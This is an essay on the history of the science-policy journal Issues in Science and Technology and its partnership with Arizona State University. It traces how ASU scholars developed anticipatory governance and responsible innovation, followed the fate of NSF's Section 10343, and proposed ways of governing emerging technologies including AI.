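# Issues in Science and Technology, Arizona State University and the governance of AI

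## The journal and its partnership with Arizona State University

*Issues in Science and Technology* (*Issues*) is an American quarterly on science and technology policy. The bodies that now make up the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the Academies), private institutions that advise the government, launched it in 1984. Arizona State University (ASU) became a co-publisher in 2013. By then, scholars at ASU had developed anticipatory governance, the idea that a society should build the capacity to manage a new technology while it still can. Both they and contributors to *Issues* have since written about how to govern artificial intelligence. The journal's back issues suggest that its outlook did not come from ASU.

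According to its *About Us* page, *Issues* lets researchers, government officials, business leaders and others with a stake in policy address a broad audience themselves. The editors contrast this with popular magazines, in which journalists report on the work of experts, and professional journals, in which experts write for one another. In their *Editorial Information* for authors, they ask for articles that recommend action as well as analyse a problem. A feature runs to 4,000 or 5,000 words and a "Perspectives" essay to about half that. Anyone who can write an informed and policy-relevant piece may propose one, and authors work without pay. An essay in *Issues* is therefore closer to a long opinion article than to a research paper.

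### Four decades of sponsors

The national academies for science and for engineering founded the journal with the Institute of Medicine, since renamed the National Academy of Medicine. Press (1984), in *From the Academies*, introduced it on their behalf as a place for informed debate on questions in which science and technology play a critical part. *New Voices*, the first issue's opening statement, argued that policy suffered because scientists and engineers were too often absent from the public process that settles such questions. But Yankelovich (1984), in the lead article, *Science and the Public Process*, also wanted the institutions of science to help rewrite the "social contract" that sustains them. Contributors to *Issues* have argued ever since about this contract, an unwritten bargain in which the government pays for research and largely leaves scientists to govern themselves, and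 society expects benefits in return.

Kevin Finneran, who arrived at the journal in 1987 and became editor-in-chief in 1991, later recalled that the editors had begun with the "face cards", people at the top of the professional and business hierarchy. The University of Texas at Dallas became a co-publisher in 1992. The Spring 2011 masthead lists it as a sponsor beside the three founding bodies, with its own liaison and with its president on the editorial board. *Keep on Truckin'*, Finneran's farewell editorial, notes that the university withdrew after the Summer 2019 issue. The journal therefore had two university publishers, as well as the Academies, for six years.

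ASU became a partner in the journal with the Fall 2013 issue. Finneran announced the partnership in an editorial, *A New Era*. He wrote that the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research centre, would lead its participation, and that the centre's co-director, Daniel Sarewitz, would take the title of Editor. Finneran expected a better website, a redesign and, above all, new authors from the networks of Sarewitz and his colleagues. According to the university's own account, *ASU, National Academies publish science policy magazine*, Sarewitz would help to re-brand and edit the magazine and wanted a wider audience for it. The partnership would also strengthen ASU's presence in Washington and carry science-policy discussion beyond the capital. Neither text mentions anticipatory governance.

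### What the partners share

The formal arrangement is modest, and much of it copies the one with Texas. In June 2026 the masthead listed two presidents, Marcia McNutt of the National Academy of Sciences and Michael Crow of ASU, and one liaison for each institution, David May and Mi-Ai Parrish. Lisa Margonelli led the editorial staff under them. The journal states that it is open to all responsible points of view and that its articles reflect only their authors' views, in almost the same words as on the 2011 masthead. An essay in *Issues* therefore does not commit ASU or the Academies, even if one of their own professors or officials wrote it.

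The journal's funding is harder to trace. Finneran called the Academies the "keystone supporter" of a magazine that was never going to be a financial success, and thanked both universities for their support, but he gave no sums. In a 2019 conversation with Sarewitz, he said the website had a hundred times as many visitors as the magazine had subscribers, but that those visitors brought in no revenue and spent less time reading.

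The journal's description of the Academies' side of the partnership has changed. Margonelli named all three Academies as co-publishers when she introduced the podcast episode *Finding Collective Advantage in Shared Knowledge*. By the end of June 2026, the journal's *About Us* page named only the National Academy of Sciences with ASU, while the National Academies' own page still named all three. Neither page gives a date or a reason for the change. The masthead is consistent with the *About Us* page, since it no longer lists the heads of the engineering and medical academies, who sat on the 2011 board. It is unclear whether the other two academies stopped paying or only the wording changed.

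Neil Shubin, an evolutionary biologist, became president of the National Academy of Sciences on 1 July 2026, according to the Academy's announcement. The journal's Summer 2026 issue carried an interview with him, *I am an unabashed optimist about the long-term future of science*. In November, *Getting the Questions Right Is Very, Very Important* (Lloyd, 2026) took up the case for rewriting science's Cold War-era social contract, 42 years after Yankelovich had asked for much the same thing.

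### CSPO and the test of outcomes

Sarewitz helped to found CSPO in 1999, according to his ASU profile, though Finneran's editorial gives 1998. It began at Columbia University in New York and moved to Arizona in 2003. The central claim of CSPO's scholars is that governments should judge science policy by the outcomes of research as well as by outputs an agency can count, such as papers and patents. Outcomes, the last word in CSPO's name, means what happens to people's health, work and surroundings.

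The fullest early statement of the claim in *Issues* is *A Science and Technology Policy Focus for the Bush Administration*, which the political scientist David Guston wrote with E. J. Woodhouse and Sarewitz in 2001. Their example was medicine, where biomedical research was flourishing on rising budgets while the American system for delivering health care worked badly and public health lagged behind that of other rich countries. They concluded that more research rarely solves a social problem by itself and that officials should weigh it against the other tools they have. They proposed creating a White House committee on social outcomes, holding public forums on research priorities, and reserving about 5 percent of every significant federal research programme for evaluating its results and studying its effects on society. Because nobody can predict particular outcomes, researchers would work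 with plausible scenarios.

The weak point is that outcomes are hard to attribute to research. A patent has a recorded owner and date, but a fall in deaths from a disease may be due as much to insurance or diet as to laboratory work. The three authors did not solve this problem, but they proposed setting aside money for evaluation, which would pay people to work on it.

Sarewitz earned a doctorate in geology at Cornell and then worked on research policy for the House of Representatives from 1989 to 1993. He worked alongside Finneran at *Issues* for six years, which he called an "apprenticeship", before becoming editor-in-chief in August 2019. CSPO marked his retirement with an undated notice, *He Told Us There'd Be Days Like These*, and by spring 2022 The New Atlantis was describing him as the journal's former editor. Margonelli, previously its senior editor, succeeded him. She had written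 books on the oil trade and on termites and had worked on energy policy at the New America Foundation, a think tank. According to her Breakthrough Institute biography, she is also a professor of practice at ASU's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, whose founding director was Guston. People from ASU have therefore run the journal since 2019, which matters more for its contents than the liaisons do.

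### Crow on scientific institutions

Crow sets out his views in *Science Institutions for a Complex, Fast-Paced World*, which he and McNutt published in the Winter 2020 issue. They begin with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime research. Bush argued that safety and prosperity depend on new knowledge, and that its most important source is academic scientists following their curiosity. He concluded that government should pay for their research and that society would get back more than it spent.

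McNutt and Crow credit this model with building the American research university but think the country has outgrown it. Nuclear proliferation, climate change and the effect of social media on expertise all result partly from applied science, and science must now help to deal with them. They also write that an elite institution that teaches a few people and trusts its discoveries to benefit everyone else is a "deeply incomplete, even impoverished" basis for the next 75 years. While Bush asked for autonomy and public money for individual scientists, McNutt and Crow want whole institutions to serve a public purpose and to produce knowledge in partnership with companies, governments and civil society. They also want universities to teach tens of millions more people.

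This is recognisably the programme Crow has pursued in Arizona, and ASU appears as a leading example of it. McNutt and Crow are more cautious about the Academies, which they say must protect the authority of science while giving advice faster and to more people. That would reform the existing adviser rather than create a new model. They present this difference as a reason for publishing *Issues* together, because institutions caught between preserving the old design and changing it need somewhere to argue. They gave this reason in 2020, and it may not be what either institution had in mind in 2013. Crow also made the point about outcomes himself when discussing the CHIPS Act on Margonelli's podcast. He said that investment on that scale called for technology assessment, the study of what a technology might do to the people who live with it.

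### What changed in 2013

ASU did not introduce this way of thinking to *Issues*, since the issues before 2013 already contain a good deal of it, some by the same people. Guston's curriculum vitae lists four articles in the journal between 1996 and 2004, all before he joined ASU in January 2005. He was teaching at Rutgers University in New Jersey, although he spent 2000–01 as a visitor at CSPO, then still at Columbia. The first article, with M. Jones and L. M. Branscomb, concerned technical advice for state governments. Sarewitz had appeared even more often. His *Social Change and Science Policy*, from 1997, warned that people might turn against science if technology altered their lives in ways they could not control. It also argued that public opposition to a technology may express a rational wish for democratic control, where scientists tended to see only ignorance.

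Guston's *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, from the Summer 2000 issue, is the more theoretical of his two main essays. It starts from the problem that researchers know more about what they are doing than whoever pays for the research. Guston uses the terms of principal-agent theory, in which a principal (here the government) delegates a task to a better-informed agent (the scientific community). The principal may choose a poor agent because it cannot tell good from bad (adverse selection), or the agent may shirk or cheat because the principal cannot see what it does (moral hazard).

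In Guston's account, the government met the second danger with trust after the Second World War. It assumed that scientists would police their own honesty and that basic research would lead by itself to products and social benefits. Both assumptions began to break down in the late 1970s. Congress looked into cases of scientific misconduct, and the National Institutes of Health eventually set up an office to oversee investigations. Laws of 1980 and 1986 gave researchers and their institutions a commercial stake in what they discovered with federal money. The government now relied on monitoring to keep research honest and on incentives to make it useful. Guston called this system "collaborative assurance". He called the offices that run it "boundary organizations", because scientists and non-scientists work in them side by side. He wanted more of these, with broader aims than catching fraud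 and licensing patents, and suggested both citizens' panels on technological choices and research projects whose questions local people help to set.

*Forget Politicizing Science. Let's Democratize Science!* followed in 2004, during a dispute over whether the administration of George W. Bush was manipulating scientific advice. Guston thought both sides were having the wrong argument. Public money and public appointments make science political in any case, so the useful questions are who gains from the politics and whether the institutions are accessible, transparent and accountable. He was not proposing to settle facts by referendum. His list was concrete:

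- lay people and users of research would help to review grant applications, mainly in programmes with a practical mission;
- large federal research programmes would set aside a few percent of their budgets for studying ethical, legal and social implications;
- Congress would get back an office of technology assessment;
- expert committees would record votes where most now settle for a vague consensus;
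- participatory technology assessment, in which informed members of the public deliberate on a technology and advise decision-makers, would become more common.

The essay already mentions CSPO, by then at ASU, as a place trying such methods. Guston expected some readers to find this approach too timid and others to see it as a threat to the autonomy of science, and he defended it as incremental.

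Sarewitz's aims as editor-in-chief, set out in his Fall 2019 editorial, *No End in Sight*, are looser than Guston's. He agreed with Guston that science is part of the political fray, and called standing outside it and demanding deference "at best a nostalgic stance". He also wanted public debate to help a democracy steer its technology. But Guston had reforms to promote, while Sarewitz wanted a marketplace of strong ideas in which facts meet competing world views, and he looked forward to printing ardent disagreement in the next issue. His table of contents is consistent with this aim. One article urged Congress to seek advice on the ethics of new science, a reform Guston might have proposed. Another warned of dangers to democracy in "climate emergency" politics, and a third defended continued use of the weed killer Roundup.

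Finneran was editor-in-chief when all four of the essays by Guston and Sarewitz described here appeared, from 1997 to 2004, long before ASU had any share in the journal. Other contributors also criticized the social contract. Margonelli searched the archive for *No Longer Free of Strings*, her Fall 2025 editorial on how the contract frayed and why it had appealed to scientists for so long. She found that the philosophers Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham had called it a myth in the same issue as Guston's 2000 essay, and that the articles had drawn ten letters in reply. Through the partnership, Sarewitz, a regular contributor who had long disputed the 1945 model, gained a hand in choosing what the journal published, and from 2019 he had the final say.

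## Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

The method behind anticipatory governance dates from 2002, eleven years before ASU had any share in *Issues*. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, saw a chance to rethink how technologies are assessed. They complained that assessors had mostly advised society on how to respond to technologies that scientists had already developed. They proposed that social scientists join a research programme at the outset, so that its scientists and engineers could hear public concerns while they could still change the design.

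Guston and Sarewitz's example was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Suppose chemists design zeolites, crystals full of tiny pores, that could float through dirty air and trap particular pollutants. Under the scheme, social scientists would study comparable cases from the past and map which laboratories were working on what. They would use surveys and studies of press coverage to find out early whether people feared breathing in the crystals. The team would then write a scenario of the crystals' effects and revise it in discussion with the laboratory's researchers and members of the public. Interviews and diaries would record whether the researchers chose different questions or applications as a result, which Guston and Sarewitz treated as a hypothesis to test. They also thought that nanotechnology was already too large a field for one assessment, and that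 the public seldom takes an interest in a technology before it reaches the market.

In their view, none of this required a forecast. Nobody can predict a hurricane far in advance, yet building codes and emergency plans reduce the damage. For technology, they favoured small decisions, close monitoring and correction. Oddly, they also wrote that technology's development is "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston later named his own programme "anticipatory governance" and gave "anticipatory" a meaning that removes the contradiction. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) traced "anticipation" to Latin words for taking something into possession beforehand. He connected it with "capacity" and denied that it was a synonym for "predict".

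This capacity consists of foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social with natural science, and Guston wanted it spread throughout society. He placed anticipatory governance between going ahead regardless and imposing a ban. The middle ground includes licences, liability rules, technical standards, codes of conduct and public protest, as well as decisions that scientists make in the laboratory.

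### The nanotechnology centre

A 2003 law on nanotechnology gave Guston the means to try this out. It called for research on the social side of the field, regular public input, and attention to social concerns within laboratory work. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had planned a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society at about $13 million, but it split the award between ASU, which received $6.2 million for 2005–10, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, which received $5 million. As a result, ASU dropped two of its four planned themes, equity and environmental health and safety, though it later brought equity back. The federal National Nanotechnology Initiative put the cost of the two centres over a decade at more than $23 million. Guston directed the ASU centre from October 2005 to September 2016.

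The centre's staff practised foresight, the study of several plausible futures, by writing short scenes of life with nanotechnologies. They drew on the scientific literature, asked researchers to correct technical mistakes, and distributed the scenes for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. They also held three scenario workshops, including one with a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease from small samples of blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston reports that this workshop led the laboratory's researchers to change the focus of their work. He does not say what they changed or whether patients stood to gain from it, although CSPO's scholars ask other research programmes to show that kind of outcome.

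The most ambitious exercise in engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society and its partners at North Carolina State University chose 74 people, roughly representative of the public, to deliberate on nanotechnology and human enhancement. They adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which lay people study a subject, question experts and write recommendations, by spreading it over six places and holding some of the discussion online. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009) called the forum a proof of concept because it worked across three time zones and lay citizens produced policy-relevant recommendations on a highly technical subject. Guston conceded that concerns about the quality of the online sessions and the demands on participants were reasonable.

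The forum was a form of participatory technology assessment. Richard Sclove argued for the practice in the *Issues* article *Reinventing Technology Assessment* and faulted the old congressional office for never learning to gather the informed views of everyday people. American universities and non-profit groups had already tried European methods of this kind at least 16 times, according to the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century*.

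Integration took place in the laboratories, where ten doctoral students carried out twenty studies of research groups in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, working with the scientists as well as observing them. Guston lists greater awareness among the scientists, changes in laboratory practice and continuing contact as typical findings. The centre also paid a third of the tuition and stipend of some science and engineering students in exchange for their time, according to *Response to NSF's Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act*, a later document by Guston and Arthur Daemmrich, CSPO's director. Some of these students added work on the social side of their subject to their dissertations.

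Guston argued that the three activities depend on one another. Citizens need scenarios to deliberate on, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what the public values. But most of the favourable evidence comes from the centre's own director, and the scientists who took part were volunteers.

### Solar cells before the factory

Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental impacts of a product from the mining of its materials to its disposal. It is easiest once a product is in production, because the analyst can measure the energy and materials the factory uses. By then the manufacturer has paid for the factory, and acting on a bad result is expensive. In a 2014 study, Ben Wender, Guston and other colleagues applied the method earlier, to solar cells still at the research stage. Guston's curriculum vitae also lists a 2012 paper that applied this early assessment to lithium-ion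 batteries with carbon-nanotube anodes.

Before a factory exists, an analyst has to estimate a product's environmental footprint by combining laboratory data with assumptions about how manufacturers will scale up the process. A single forecast of a future solar panel's footprint would probably be wrong, so it is more useful to compare several plausible scenarios. If one material accounts for most of the footprint in nearly all of them, researchers can look for a substitute before anyone has invested in the original.

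According to Guston, early assessment lets researchers guide a technology towards a lower environmental burden. He gives no example of a cell redesigned as a result, and the ranking of materials is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Still, this may be the most practical form of the approach, because it expresses a public concern in quantities that engineers already use.

### Responsible innovation

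Responsible innovation is the practice of working with the people a technology affects to consider its purposes and social effects during research and design. *Responsible research and innovation*, by Jack Stilgoe and Guston, describes a framework that Stilgoe and other colleagues published in 2013. It has four elements: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions) and responsiveness. Much of this is the same as anticipatory governance but in different terms, and Guston has promoted both. He proposed university "centers for responsible innovation" as early as 2002, and Miles Brundage, one of his co-authors, has applied responsible innovation to AI.

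Responsible innovation differs from anticipatory governance mainly in its reach. Anticipatory governance had often relied on experiments with willing academics, while advocates of responsible innovation want to change how funders, universities and companies normally work. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of the framework, and funders in Norway and the Netherlands set up responsible innovation programmes. Stilgoe and Guston also place more emphasis on asking whether a social problem needs a technological solution at all.

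Some official backers of responsible innovation had a narrower interest. European policymakers wanted to avoid another public rejection like that of genetically modified crops, and the Dutch had abandoned a rollout of smart energy meters after noticing the privacy problem too late. Funders who remember these cases may care more about winning public acceptance than about whether the objectors are right.

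*Responsible innovation* (Valdivia and Guston, 2015), written for American readers, places the idea between two rivals, the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation. The precautionary principle calls for action against a plausible and serious harm even when nobody can estimate its probability. Advocates of permissionless innovation regard rules made in advance as inefficient or dangerous. Valdivia and Guston accepted markets as a way to organise innovation but pointed to what they called "public value failure", in which a product sells well but damages something most people value, such as privacy. They promised that responsible innovation would expand the options of researchers and businesses without slowing them down. This is hard to reconcile with their proposal for university centres modelled partly on the boards that protect human research subjects. Those boards can block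 a study, and researchers could ignore a centre that lacked this power.

### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann accepts that people should prepare for trouble, but in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014) he denies that this requires even tentative knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear plant, and learner drivers watch for a child running after a ball. They prepare for things that can happen in the world as it is, and they know about them because similar things have happened before.

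Nordmann considers it paternalistic to judge a world transformed by a new technology on behalf of its future inhabitants, who will have absorbed the technology into their lives and changed their values along the way. He adds that nobody can know which breakthroughs and social changes will occur before then. He contrasts rising sea levels, a trend in the present world, with machines that read minds, whose effects on privacy would depend on a series of discoveries that nobody has made. Looking too hard at imagined futures can also lead people to miss present developments. Nordmann thinks fracking surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the latest science to decide the future energy mix and overlooked an old idea that was already spreading.

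Guston partly answers this criticism by distinguishing anticipation from prediction. The centre offered several futures as material for discussion and never claimed to know which would come about. But Nordmann had anticipated that defence and included knowledge "short of prediction" in his criticism. The centre's staff did care enough about the plausibility of their scenes to organise an international workshop on what plausibility means. Nordmann would have people judge such a scene as they would a utopia or a traveller's tale, by asking whether they would want to live that way. He quotes Guston's worry about this restraint, that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate its injustices.

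Nordmann's position differs from anticipatory governance less in practice than in philosophy. He says his critique is in line with various forms of real-time assessment, and it mostly doesn't apply to citizens' panels or to social scientists working in laboratories. Even a scenario workshop can be consistent with his critique if the participants use the scenario to examine what the laboratory is doing now. His objection is strongest when a sponsor presents a speculative future as already on its way, so that society can only prepare for it.

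In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston addressed related criticisms that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars so close to the scientists would share their hubris. He concluded that his approach could help turn technology towards more humane ends, though it might not be a complete solution.

### The National Academy of Medicine's framework

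On the Academies' side of the partnership, a National Academy of Medicine committee developed a scheme that has much in common with Guston's. *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies* (Mathews, Fabi and Offodile, 2022) presents the committee's work on technologies that spread beyond the clinic. Its main example is a device that passes a weak electric current through the scalp. Some doctors abroad use it to treat depression, while American companies sell versions, with little oversight, to people who want to concentrate better.

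The committee wrote three case studies, on this device, telemedicine and regenerative medicine. Each covers the technology's history, current uses and ethical problems, and compares how universities, health care, government, companies and consumers shape it. One surprise was that investors were wary of the stimulation devices partly because customers buy the device once and pay no subscription, so a business model was influencing the technology's development even without good evidence that the technology worked. Each study ends with a story set 10 to 15 years in the future. In one, a personnel executive in 2030 has given brain-computer interfaces to more than 90 percent of the company's employees and wonders how to separate their private thoughts from their professional ones.

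Like those at Guston's centre, the stories are meant to expose problems, not to predict anything. The committee used them to test a set of principles in three tiers. The first consists of broad values such as justice and autonomy, the second of 16 goals for governance, and the third of specific policy tools, which were still unfinished in 2022. The committee included scientists, clinicians, ethicists, social scientists and investors. Public engagement was one of the subjects they considered, but Mathews and her co-authors describe no citizens' panel and no work inside laboratories. The result is closer to the expert reports of the old Office of Technology Assessment, from which the case-study format partly derives.

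*Issues* published two replies under the title *Making Space for Technology Governance*. A social scientist at North Carolina State University, who had helped draft the diagram of the principles, praised the work but called such models common in the academic literature. She wrote that they will have no effect until there are places in policymaking to use them. She argued that governance happens late, between a company and a regulator with limited powers, because politicians equate new technology with social good. She wanted independent bodies that include the people affected and have the power to constrain or enable a technology. The same criticism applies to Guston's centre, which could persuade laboratories but had no authority over them.

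### Section 10343

Congress created a possible opening of this kind in August 2022, in the CHIPS and Science Act. Section 10343, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Research ethics*, gave NSF 24 months to revise its instructions to applicants. Proposals would have to address ethical and societal considerations where applicable, and reviewers would have to weigh them in deciding awards. In his 2023 *Issues* essay, *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"*, Guston called the change historic because it would cover the foundation's whole portfolio. He expected applicants to do one or more of three things: state the foreseeable risks or assert that there are none, plan how to reduce them, or bring in partners who could help.

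Guston proposed looking for such risks with methods his centre had used, including early life-cycle assessment and social research in laboratories. NSF usually takes the community it consults to mean the researchers it funds. Guston urged it to include lay people as well, and to use participatory technology assessment. By then, NASA, the Department of Energy and other agencies had supported such assessments on subjects including gene editing and defending the planet from asteroids.

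Guston based his warning on the foundation's "broader impacts" rule. Since 1997 NSF has asked reviewers to judge a proposal's benefits to society as well as its intellectual merit. The philosopher Adam Briggle objected that the rule treats every impact as positive, although innovation produces losers too. He called the rule a "sleight of hand", a threat of accountability that leaves science as it was. Guston feared that NSF might likewise carry out the new mandate without changing science.

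The replies in *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society* were mostly favourable to the essay but exposed two gaps in it. Andreen Soley of New America asked who counts as "the public". She wanted researchers to involve the people most vulnerable to harm from technology, such as victims of technological abuse and communities most exposed to climate change. The 2008 method would struggle to do this, because a representative group of 74 people will contain very few of them. Organisers may have to choose between a panel that resembles the country and one that gives more seats to the people most at risk.

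Angela Bednarek and Ben Miyamoto of the Pew Charitable Trusts supported engagement but asked for rigorous studies of when it makes research more useful, and for whom. They wrote that existing work was scattered across fields and had influenced funders only inconsistently. Guston and Sarewitz had proposed measuring such effects 21 years earlier, and the request suggests that little evidence had accumulated since. Congress may have had something more modest in mind. In a third reply, Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan described the provision as consistent with scientific self-governance, with researchers turning to ethicists or professional guidelines when they need help.

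NSF missed its deadline of 9 August 2024. Eighteen days later it opened a consultation with its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which asked what risks worried people and how reviewers might take them into account. In their response, Guston and Daemmrich advised against relying on the usual definition of risk as a hazard multiplied by its probability. This definition cannot show who gains and who loses, and it requires data that do not exist for a new technology. They thought AI needed the most attention but did not want it to crowd out fields such as synthetic biology.

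Guston and Daemmrich saw two ways to carry out Section 10343. Reviewers could treat ethical and social questions as part of a proposal's intellectual merit, or applicants could add a separate statement, like the data management plans they already submit. They found the first more rigorous and the second easier to introduce, though they feared that universities would produce boilerplate. They suggested starting with a few large or interdisciplinary programmes. In the 2023 essay, Guston cited a synthetic biology centre as a precedent because NSF had made a social component a condition of its funding. In 2024 he used the same centre as a warning against adding social science to existing research. He recalled one compulsory collaboration of this kind in which the teams lacked a shared vocabulary and respect for each other and ended up alienated. Section 10343 might avoid some of these problems,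 since applicants would have to think about the social questions before they submit a proposal.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded related work in the meantime. With philanthropic partners, it runs a programme called Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, and it said after the first awards that it expected a second round. But this is a separate competition and does not affect applicants for ordinary research grants. NSF's general instructions to applicants took effect in May 2024, before the consultation began. The grants site Granted AI still listed them as current in 2026, with supplementary notices from December 2025 and January 2026. NSF used the first supplement to implement another section of the same law, which bars most grants to universities that have contracts with Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres.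 More than two years after the deadline, there is no clear sign that NSF has implemented Section 10343.

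## Arizona State scholars on governing AI

Several scholars with ties to ASU think that AI moves too fast for ordinary regulation and needs coordinated oversight that can adapt as it changes. The main statement of this position in *Issues* is *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 essay by Gary Marchant, a law professor at ASU, and Wendell Wallach, then a scholar at Yale University's bioethics centre. They proposed a Governance Coordination Committee for each emerging technology (one whose uses, risks and rules are not yet settled). The committee would rely first on soft law, meaning codes, standards and voluntary programmes that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce.

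### The Governance Coordination Committee

Marchant and Wallach worried about crowding as well as speed. In nanotechnology, federal agencies, companies, campaign groups, standards bodies and university centres, including Guston's, had worked separately on the same questions and produced more than a dozen significant soft-law schemes. Marchant and Wallach saw some strength in this variety, but they thought the schemes never gained enough influence to make a real difference because nobody coordinated them.

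The proposed committee would start by tracking the technology and the rules, codes and voluntary programmes that applied to it. Its staff would compare these to find gaps, overlaps and contradictions, giving priority to gaps that left serious risks uncovered. In the essay's example of a committee on drones, the staff might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration was not going to deal with privacy and surveillance, or pay for anyone else to do so. They would then work out with the industry, legislators and advocacy groups who should do this and who should pay.

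Hundreds of organisations might take part in the new committee. Marchant and Wallach contrasted it with the committees of the National Research Council, then the Academies' research arm. On those committees, 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in a question meet partly in private and write a consensus report. The new committee would include people with a stake and meet openly. It would try to narrow their differences without expecting them to agree. It would publish reports and recommendations, and tell journalists and the public which feared harms were close and which were speculative. It would not change regulators' powers or generate new data itself.

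When the staff found a gap, their mandate would require them to look for a voluntary solution first and turn to legislation only if voluntary measures proved impossible or insufficient. One reason is that any group can launch a code or certification scheme without waiting for a federal agency, and can adapt it as the technology changes. The committee would also have bargaining power, because it could warn an industry that it would otherwise recommend a law, which was likely to be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. Legislators would also be more likely to listen to a request for a law if they knew the committee had tried the alternatives.

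Marchant and Wallach conceded that soft law is generally unenforceable, that companies can stay out of it, and that it lacks the formal opportunities for public participation that government rule-making provides. The committee's warning to industry would also have little effect unless the legislature seemed ready to act.

They also wanted the committee to influence the pace of technological development, which they compared to an economy that can stagnate or overheat. If a field was stuck, the committee might encourage coordinated research funding or help companies out of a tangle of patents. In other cases, society would need to deal with a problem before companies released their products, but the committee could press for such a delay only through advice, influence and good relations with the parties.

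### Precedents and objections

The closest precedent for a coordinating body was the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON). It held forums on health and environmental risks, built a database of published studies and ran an online guide to handling nanomaterials safely. Most of its money came from industrial members, who each paid $50,000 a year, and this made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. Marchant and Wallach also cited the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which had published influential reports and identified gaps in regulation. All three had stopped work by 2015.

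The ICON fees are relevant to the question of where the money would come from, which Marchant and Wallach thought was probably the hardest objection to answer. They advised against relying on industry alone. Congress or a private foundation could pay, or government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and car manufacturers do for the Health Effects Institute. If companies contributed, independent experts could decide how to spend the money, an arrangement the mobile-phone industry had used for safety research.

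Their answer on legitimacy was less complete. They suggested that a respected retired leader from industry, government, the military or academia might take up the cause, with a steering committee that represented all sides. They admitted that a committee's influence, authority and credibility would depend on one another, which makes it hard for a new body to acquire any of them. They anticipated that readers might call the plan "hopelessly naive" and replied that governments and private institutions have carried out complicated solutions once they recognised a need, though too often only after a tragedy.

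They therefore asked for a pilot project. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Wallach and Marchant had suggested trying it on robotics or synthetic biology. By 2015 they had added AI. No regulatory agency had jurisdiction over AI's potential risks, and people had not yet taken fixed sides on it the way they had on genetically modified food.

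### Maynard on speed and risk

Andrew Maynard, an ASU professor who trained as a physicist, worked on two of these precedents. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he sat on ICON's executive committee from 2004 to 2011 and was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies from 2005 to 2010. He addressed AI in a CSPO seminar in Washington on 15 December 2023.

In his slides for the seminar, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Maynard described a cycle in which people innovate to solve a problem and some of the solution's consequences become new problems. If a harm takes twenty years to build up and engineers need five years to find a remedy, society can proceed by trial and error. If the harm takes six months, it will spread long before the remedy is ready and may set off further harms in the meantime. Maynard asked whether AI could make consequences arrive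 faster than conventional policymaking can respond.

Maynard posed this as a question, and his slides do not measure either timescale. The ASU News report on the seminar, *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, goes further and states that earlier innovations "always moved faster than the societal consequences". That is hard to reconcile with another of his slides, which attributes the vast majority of today's social, environmental and economic challenges to past innovation. If he is right, society was already failing to keep up in many cases, and AI may mainly worsen an existing problem.

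Maynard's remedies include "agile regulation", in which regulators would keep pace with the industry and learn from the technology as it changed. "We cannot stop the emergence of transformative AI," ASU News quoted him as saying. "All we can do is steer it." But regulators who learn from experience need time to find and correct mistakes, and Maynard worries that AI may not leave them enough. His argument therefore supports checks before release at least as much as quicker regulation afterwards.

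Maynard first proposed his broader approach, "risk innovation", in 2015. He treats risk as a threat to anything people value now or may value in future, including trust or a sense of control over their lives, rather than as a hazard multiplied by its probability. He is most interested in "orphan risks", which organisations overlook because no agreed tools or standards exist for handling them. He lists eighteen, including loss of agency, damage to privacy, geopolitics and the misuse of a technology by people its makers did not anticipate.

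A worksheet from his laboratory turns this into a procedure. A company writes down three things of value to itself, its investors, its customers and the community, and chooses the two or three that matter most. It circles the orphan risks that threaten them, plans a few small steps for the next three months, then reviews the results. In the seminar, Maynard applied the worksheet to a hypothetical AI company controlled by a non-profit, whose investors would want financial returns while communities would want fair access. The exercise could reveal such a conflict early. However, the worksheet's examples of useful steps include reading an article and writing a blog post, which is a very modest response to the danger he described. Using the worksheet is also voluntary, and the company decides whose values come first.

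Maynard does not appear to have written about AI for *Issues*. His *Curriculum Vitae*, updated in December 2025, lists no articles in the journal. The nearest match is a 2007 chapter on nanoparticle safety in a British book series with a similar name, *Issues in Environmental Science and Technology*. The list of his writing for the public is only a selection, so it may omit a short piece. He is connected with the partnership through ASU and CSPO, and has published on AI mainly elsewhere, including in The Conversation and his own newsletter.

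Maynard's recent work is more about living with AI than about regulating it. In 2025 he and Jeffrey Abbott published *AI and the Art of Being Human*, a practical guide, and he gave talks on the subject in Berlin and Lisbon. But the Future of Being Human initiative, which he directs at ASU, has also publicised a framework for overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In his newsletter article *The "hard" concept of care in technology innovation*, Maynard asks whether carelessness could turn people and their creations into monsters. In another, *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, he asks what might go wrong as people remove the guardrails from AI.

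### Brundage on a general-purpose technology

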